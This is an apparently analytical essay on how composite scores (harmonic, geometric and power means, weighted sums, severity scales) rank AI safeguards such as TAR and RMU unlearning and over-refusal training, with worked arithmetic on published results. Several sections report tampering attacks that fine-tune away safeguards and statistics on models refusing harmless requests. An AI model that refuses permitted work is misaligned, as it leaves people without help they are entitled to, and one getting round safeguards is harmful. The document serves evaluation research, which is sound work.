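The power mean is the ordinary average at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. A lower p penalises imbalance more. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) rejects the ordinary average because a model with perfect accuracy and 10% efficiency would still score 0.55. It uses the harmonic mean and claims that no other smooth mean of its kind penalises imbalance as much. This is wrong, because the power mean at p = −2 is just as smooth and gives the same model 0.14, while the harmonic mean gives it 0.18. The harmonic mean is one of many possible levels of strictness, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer it.

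### TOFU's model utility

The best-known harmonic mean in unlearning comes from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained language models on all of them. An unlearning method must then remove knowledge of 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. To measure what remains, they test the model on the other invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world, which are increasingly distant from the forget set.

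On each subject they compute three numbers between 0 and 1:

- the probability that the model gives to the correct answer
- ROUGE, the overlap between the model's own answer and the correct one
- a truth score, max(0, 1 − R), where R is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct one, with all probabilities adjusted for length.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results:

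model utility = 9 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₉)

Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that low scores would not be averaged out. If eight of the numbers are 0.9 and the ninth is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.48. A small gain in the 0.1 then raises utility 81 times as much as the same gain in one of the 0.9s, because the effect is proportional to 1/x², where x is the number being raised.

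This sensitivity helps reveal losses in adjacent domains, which an ordinary average hides. In an experiment that made Llama-2-7B unlearn ten invented authors, ROUGE fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real ones, and barely changed on world facts. But the harmonic mean becomes erratic when any score is close to zero, as a chance-adjusted score is when accuracy falls almost to chance. After RMU, Zephyr scored 25.9% in virology, or 0.033 on a chance-adjusted scale. If the other 56 MMLU subjects had lost nothing, the harmonic mean over all 57 would be 0.66. It would be 0.81 if the virology score were one percentage point higher, and zero if it were exactly 25%. Noise of a few points on one small test could therefore change the overall score substantially.

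Maini and colleagues keep utility and forgetting separate, arguing that unlearning is best evaluated on two axes. They measure forgetting by the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. Averaging this p-value with utility would also be a poor choice, because the same difference between two models gives a smaller p-value when the test has more questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still reports utility and forgetting separately.

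### Scoring TAR and RMU

Tamirisa and colleagues' biology results are a good test of the scores because no model in them is best on both measures. The scores below are arithmetic on the published figures, not results that Tamirisa and colleagues report. The undefended Llama-3-8B scored 67.3% on retained MMLU and 70.5% on WMDP-Bio, and guessing gives 25% on both, so the chance-adjusted measures are

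a = (retained MMLU − 25) / (67.3 − 25)

r = (70.5 − WMDP-Bio after attacks) / (70.5 − 25)

For TAR at λ_TR = 4, these are

a = (54.7 − 25) / 42.3 = 0.70

r = (70.5 − 35.2) / 45.5 = 0.78

For TAR at λ_TR = 1:

a = (62.5 − 25) / 42.3 = 0.89

r = (70.5 − 39.9) / 45.5 = 0.67

And for RMU, which scored 65.8% on retained MMLU and 64.9% on WMDP-Bio after the attacks:

a = (65.8 − 25) / 42.3 = 0.96

r = (70.5 − 64.9) / 45.5 = 0.12

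The geometric means are √(0.70 × 0.78) = 0.74, √(0.89 × 0.67) = 0.77 and √(0.96 × 0.12) = 0.34. The table also lists the other scores and two extreme cases: the undefended model and the nearly useless one that SOPHON produced.

| Model | a | r | Equal-weight sum | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RMU | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
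| TAR, λ_TR = 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | **0.78** | **0.77** | **0.76** | 0.67 |
| TAR, λ_TR = 4 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | **0.70** |
| SOPHON | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Both TAR models rank well ahead of RMU on all four scores. The rankings differ only in which TAR model comes first, which is λ_TR = 4 under the minimum and λ_TR = 1 under the other three scores. Among the power means, the order changes at a p of about −6, so λ_TR = 4 comes first only under scores much stricter than the harmonic mean.

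With a weighted sum, which model scores highest depends on w, the weight on benign ability. SOPHON scores highest when w is below 0.19, TAR at λ_TR = 4 when it is between 0.19 and 0.36, TAR at λ_TR = 1 when it is between 0.36 and 0.86, and the undefended model when it is above 0.86. RMU does not score highest at any weight, although no other model dominates it.

The fixed-level rule's result also depends on where someone sets the limit. If WMDP-Bio accuracy after the attacks must stay below 40%, TAR at λ_TR = 1 qualifies by a tenth of a point and is chosen because it has the highest ability among the settings that qualify. A limit of 39% rules it out, and λ_TR = 4 is chosen instead.

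These differences are small enough to be noise. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, which gives the post-attack scores a standard error of about 1.4 points, or 0.03 in r. If the errors are independent, the two TAR models' geometric means differ by 0.034 with a standard error of about 0.023, and their minimums differ by 0.030 with a standard error of about 0.032. Neither standard error includes the variation between training runs. The published data aren't enough to tell which λ_TR is better under either score, so the choice of mean matters less here than it seems to.

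### What counts as zero

Chance adjustment has a larger effect. Suppose we skip it and take the geometric mean of retained accuracy and post-attack error (100 minus WMDP-Bio accuracy). The undefended model then gets

√(67.3 × (100 − 70.5)) = √(67.3 × 29.5) = 44.6

instead of 0. RMU gets 48.1, TAR 61.3 at λ_TR = 1 and 59.5 at λ_TR = 4. A model that guesses every answer gets √(25 × 75) = 43.3, nearly as much as the undefended one. About 44 points of every score are thus available to a model with no safeguard or no knowledge, and RMU's apparent 48.1 is only a few points above that floor.

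Skipping the adjustment also reverses the ranking by minimum score, putting TAR at λ_TR = 1 (60.1, its post-attack error) above TAR at λ_TR = 4 (54.7, its retained accuracy). Two teams could therefore both report "the minimum of ability and robustness" for these two models but recommend different ones if only one team made the adjustment.

The definition of robustness can matter even more. The February 2025 revision of the TAR paper includes a version without the initial safeguard, which scored 62.5% on retained MMLU and 35.5% on WMDP-Bio after the attacks. That gives it an a of 0.89 and an r of 0.77, and it ranks first on all four scores, with a geometric mean of 0.83. But it scored 47.3% on WMDP-Bio before any attack, so an adversary could get more hazardous knowledge from it without attacking it. If robustness uses the higher of the two WMDP-Bio scores, r falls to 0.51 and the geometric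 mean to 0.67, below both TAR models. Adversaries don't have to fine-tune a model, so a score for open-weight models should always include the model's performance as released.

### The same scores on other results

Each cell in the next table gives the winner. "Reasoning and refusals" uses Huang and colleagues' results for s1.1-32B and the Qwen chat model it was built on. Here a is the chance-adjusted reasoning average relative to s1.1-32B before safety training, and r is the share of that model's harmful answers that disappeared. The TRADES row compares the six weights listed earlier for ResNet-18, using plain percentages. In the last row, a is the share of harmless requests that Qwen3-8B did not refuse, and r is the share of its responses that were safe.

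| Case | Equal-weight sum | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Weight 2 | Weight 4 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
| TAR and RMU | λ_TR = 1 | λ_TR = 1 | λ_TR = 1 | λ_TR = 4 |
| Reasoning and refusals | DirectRefusal | DirectRefusal | Original Qwen | Original Qwen |
| Over-refusal in Qwen3-8B | IFPO | IFPO | IFPO | IFPO |

For TRADES, stricter scores select stronger training because robust accuracy is the lower of the two numbers at every weight, and a stricter score gives the lower number more influence. Certified training on CIFAR-10 has the same imbalance. Where ability is the lower number, stricter scores select weaker training.

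The reasoning row is more worrying. DirectRefusal has the highest geometric mean at 0.658, just ahead of SafeChain and the original Qwen, which both score 0.653. The original Qwen had neither reasoning training nor safety training, but it has the highest harmonic mean and minimum because it is mediocre on both measures. These scores reward balance, so they can favour a model that is of no use to a developer who needs a reasoning model.

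In the last row, the scores agree because IFPO, the final training stage of Wang and colleagues' method, has the best average on both measures. It produced safe responses to 99.0% of harmful requests and refused 4.3% of harmless ones. But the refusal average depends heavily on OR-Bench's hard set, where IFPO refused 5.2% and the untrained model 15.1%. On the other four tests together, IFPO refused 4.1% and the untrained model 2.6%. Wang and colleagues took their harmless training prompts from OR-Bench's larger collection, so the gain on its hard set may not carry over to other requests. The agreement between scores doesn't rule this out, because they all use the same numbers.

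Within this case, approaches with nearly the same harmonic mean can also have large differences that most users and safety teams would care a great deal about. A one-sentence safety prompt scores 85.7, with 12.7% of harmless requests refused and 84.2% of harmful ones answered safely. STAR-1 training scores 85.8, with rates of 18.9% and 91.2%. A system that looks up safety rules without further training scores 85.9, with rates of 22.7% and 96.6%.

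### Scores designed for language models

Che and colleagues' unlearning score subtracts the loss of benign ability from the loss of hazardous knowledge:

score = [(W₀ − W) − (U₀ − U)] / (W₀ − 0.25)

W is WMDP-Bio accuracy, U is benign ability, and the subscript 0 marks the undefended model. U is a weighted average of MMLU (one quarter), the AGIEval exam questions (one quarter) and MT-Bench (one half). Che and colleagues give MT-Bench more weight because it is the only one of the three that measures fluency. The undefended model scores 0, and a model that loses all hazardous knowledge but no benign ability scores 1.

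For TAR, U fell from 0.6525 to 0.2725 and WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.28, so its score is

(0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45 = 0.09

RMU scores 0.84, and representation rerouting scores 0.96, the best of the eight methods. The ranking of TAR and RMU is the reverse of that in the previous calculation, but this score uses WMDP accuracy before any attack, so it doesn't measure the resistance to tampering that TAR was built to provide. The next table shows the score recalculated with WMDP accuracy after the strongest tampering attack on each model, and with MMLU as the only measure of benign ability.

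| Measure of benign ability | RMU, before attacks | TAR, before attacks | RMU, after strongest attack | TAR, after strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, as published | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| MMLU alone | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

TAR wins in only one of the four combinations, the one that counts attacks and ignores conversation. All four use the same formula. For this pair of methods, the choice of what to measure affects the result far more than the choice of how to average the measurements.

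*OpenUnlearning* (2025) combines three measures on the TOFU task with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/forgetting + 1/privacy + 1/utility)

The privacy term comes from tests that try to detect whether a text was in the training data. It falls if the model forgets too little, or forgets so much that it behaves unlike a model that never saw the forget set. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses the same three-part score and explains that this keeps a strong result on one measure from masking a weak one on another. The paper replaces any value below 10⁻¹² with 10⁻¹² so that the formula never divides by zero.

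The first four numerical columns below are published results for four of the eight methods. The last two are arithmetic on them.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Published score | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
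| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

Gradient difference ranks last of the eight methods on the published score, second on the ordinary average and first if we leave out privacy. *OpenUnlearning* warns that different ranking schemes can order the methods very differently. The tuning may have widened these gaps. Each method had 27 trials, but the team chose settings by forgetting and utility alone, because the privacy tests need data and a reference model that a real developer wouldn't have. Methods such as AltPO might have done better on privacy if the team had tuned them for it.

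A model that never saw the forget set is the ideal outcome, but it scores only 0.58 because its forgetting is 0.31. Forgetting beyond that level raises the score without improving the model, and only the privacy term limits the increase.

Some recent formulas measure something narrower than their names suggest. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax much as *SAVeR²* does, except that a gain counts as a negative tax. The formula contains no measure of safety, so the method with the lowest tax may be the one that did nothing. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025), a study of role-playing chatbots, computes safety's share as

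P = e^S / (e^S + e^U)

where S and U are average safety and utility. Dividing through by e^S gives 1 / (1 + e^(U − S)), which depends only on the difference between the two. A model with 0.9 on both and a model with 0.1 on both get 0.5. The formula measures whether a model leans towards safety or utility, and it can't be used to choose the better one.

### Comparing methods at equal ability

Another approach holds benign ability constant and compares only robustness. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) averages each unlearned model's weights with the original model's, as Lin and colleagues did to reduce the alignment tax. It adjusts the proportion for each model until all of them perform equally well on the material they should retain, then compares how much each has forgotten. This avoids comparing one method at a weak setting with another at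 a strong one.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* requires each defence to keep at least 95% of the reference model's ability before it is attacked, and *GRU* reports results at 85%, 90% and 95%. The choice of target decides which of the TAR paper's published models qualify. At 95% of Llama's 67.3%, the minimum is 63.9%, which excludes both TAR models. The most robust model left is LLMU, which scored 61.3% on WMDP-Bio after the attacks. At 90% or 85%, the most robust model that qualifies is TAR at λ_TR = 1, and at 80% it is TAR at λ_TR = 4. If the 90% target is adjusted for chance, so that it applies to the lead over guessing, the minimum rises from 60.6% to 63.1% and TAR at λ_TR = 1 no longer qualifies.

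Averaging a TAR model's weights with the original's might produce a version that meets the 95% ability target, but nobody knows how much resistance to fine-tuning it would keep. Using a fixed target also hides how much ability was lost. The gradient-sealing paper leaves ability out of its main tables because every defence has met the target, so readers can't tell whether a defence lost 5% or nothing. If ability is measured with MMLU, as in that paper's WMDP experiments, a model can meet a 95% target after losing all its virology knowledge.

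### Adjacent ability as a third term

The TAR paper's retained score gives adjacent ability a weight of zero, and an average over all 57 MMLU subjects would give four adjacent ones only 7%. With a separate term, the developer can choose the weight:

score = (a × r)^((1 − u)/2) × v^u

v is chance-adjusted ability in the adjacent domain and u is its weight. At u = 0 the score is the geometric mean of a and r, and at u = 1/3 all three terms count equally. No published values of v exist for these models, so the next table uses invented ones, which assume that stronger training does more damage in the adjacent domain.

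| Model | v (invented) | u = 0 | u = 0.2 | u = 1/3 | u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.46 | **0.53** |
| TAR, λ_TR = 1 | 0.30 | **0.77** | **0.64** | **0.56** | 0.48 |
| TAR, λ_TR = 4 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

With these values, RMU scores higher than TAR (λ_TR = 4) when u is above 0.35, and higher than TAR (λ_TR = 1) when u is above 0.45. A university biology department might reasonably set u that high, while a general chatbot provider might set it near zero.

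One comparison doesn't depend on the invented numbers. With equal weights, the product a × r is 0.596 for TAR at λ_TR = 1 and 0.545 at λ_TR = 4, so λ_TR = 4 would beat λ_TR = 1 if it kept at least 9.5% more adjacent ability. That difference is small, and the two runs may have used different retain data, so it is possible. Which of the two is better could therefore depend on adjacent ability, which wasn't measured.

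A third term can also distort the score if the adjacent test overlaps with the restricted subject, as introductory virology does with WMDP-Bio. A high v would then partly mean that the safeguard failed, and the same knowledge would raise the score through v while lowering it through r. The adjacent questions need to cover only knowledge that a developer is content for everyone to have.

### The case for one number

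Some tasks require a single number. A program that searches hundreds of settings, for example, needs one to select which result to keep. Nurlanov and colleagues introduced ART partly to select models from a Pareto front. They had to choose one function for this, though any increasing function of accuracy and radius would have worked.

If every paper reports the same score on the same tests, a team also can't claim progress by switching to whichever measure its method does best on. This safeguard against selective reporting works only while the baseline stays the same, because chance-adjusted scores are relative to the undefended model and can stay level while the absolute danger grows. For example, if a newer base model scores 90% on WMDP-Bio and a safeguard achieves the same r of 0.78 as TAR, the safeguarded model's accuracy after the attacks would be about 39.6%, compared with 35.2% for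 the TAR model. The unadjusted WMDP score is more informative for tracking risk over several years.

### Hidden value judgements

Any average sets an exchange rate between safety and usefulness, and most papers don't justify the rate they use. The geometric mean, as with ART, values a point of r at a/r points of a, which is 0.9 points for TAR at λ_TR = 4, 1.3 at λ_TR = 1 and 7.8 for RMU. Nobody argued for these rates, which follow from each model's values of a and r.

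Defenders of a single score can reply that choosing a model requires this judgement anyway. A developer who picks a model from a plot also trades safety for usefulness, but without writing down the rate. *Think Before You Code* (2026) makes the judgement explicit by basing its score for generated code on stated rules about which outcomes are better. Working code from a model that misses the safety problem gets 1.0, and so does a response that handles the problem fully but contains no working code, because the paper treats pure utility and pure safety as equally incomplete. Working code with a warning must score higher than either. A reader who thinks unsafe code is worse than no code can therefore see which rule to change.

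Publishing results under several scores is another good answer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audits tests of AI agents, including R-Judge, whose headline F1 score leaves out how often a model correctly calls a safe case safe. On a test where half the cases are unsafe, a model that calls every case unsafe gets an F1 of 0.67. The audit recomputed every result involving R-Judge under four measures. Only one result depended on the choice of measure, and the audit already treated that result as exploratory. This check takes little extra work when the underlying counts are available.

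### Harms that an average can offset

The objection to averages is most serious when a failure could be catastrophic. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) uses the CoSA-Score, the average over all responses of

helpfulness × safety

where helpfulness runs from 0 to 1 and safety is +1 or −1. Take 100 requests, of which one asks for help with a biological weapon. A model that answers all of them, with a helpfulness of 0.9 on the harmless ones and 1 on the weapon, scores (99 × 0.9 − 1) / 100 = 0.881. A model that refuses the dangerous request but also wrongly refuses three harmless ones scores (96 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.864. The model that helps to build the weapon ranks higher.

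Weighting by severity improves on this but may not go far enough. *SciHazard* (2026) scores the harmfulness of a response as

H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the severity of the request from 1 to 5, and R is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. E rates how easily someone could carry out the answer, and N rates how much new risk it adds, each from 1 to 4. A complete answer to a request of the highest severity scores 5, so it counts as much as five complete answers to requests of the lowest severity. A scale from 1 to 5 can't represent harms that differ by a factor of thousands.

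One solution is to publish the distribution of harm next to the average. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports how many responses fall into each severity category and finds that its training moves responses into less severe categories. A count of unsafe responses would miss that improvement, and an average could hide a shift toward more severe harm.

A stricter solution is to set a limit on severe failures and rank only the models that meet it. Better performance in conversation then can't offset help with building a weapon, which is what critics of averages want. But the limit can't be zero, because no known safeguard for a capable model eliminates the risk, so a zero limit would reject every useful model. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, although they can do so once and in public.

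Showing that a model meets such a limit also takes many tests. If a safeguard has no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A perfect record on 300 dangerous requests is compatible with a failure rate of 1%, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for requests like those in the test, and an adversary can choose different ones.
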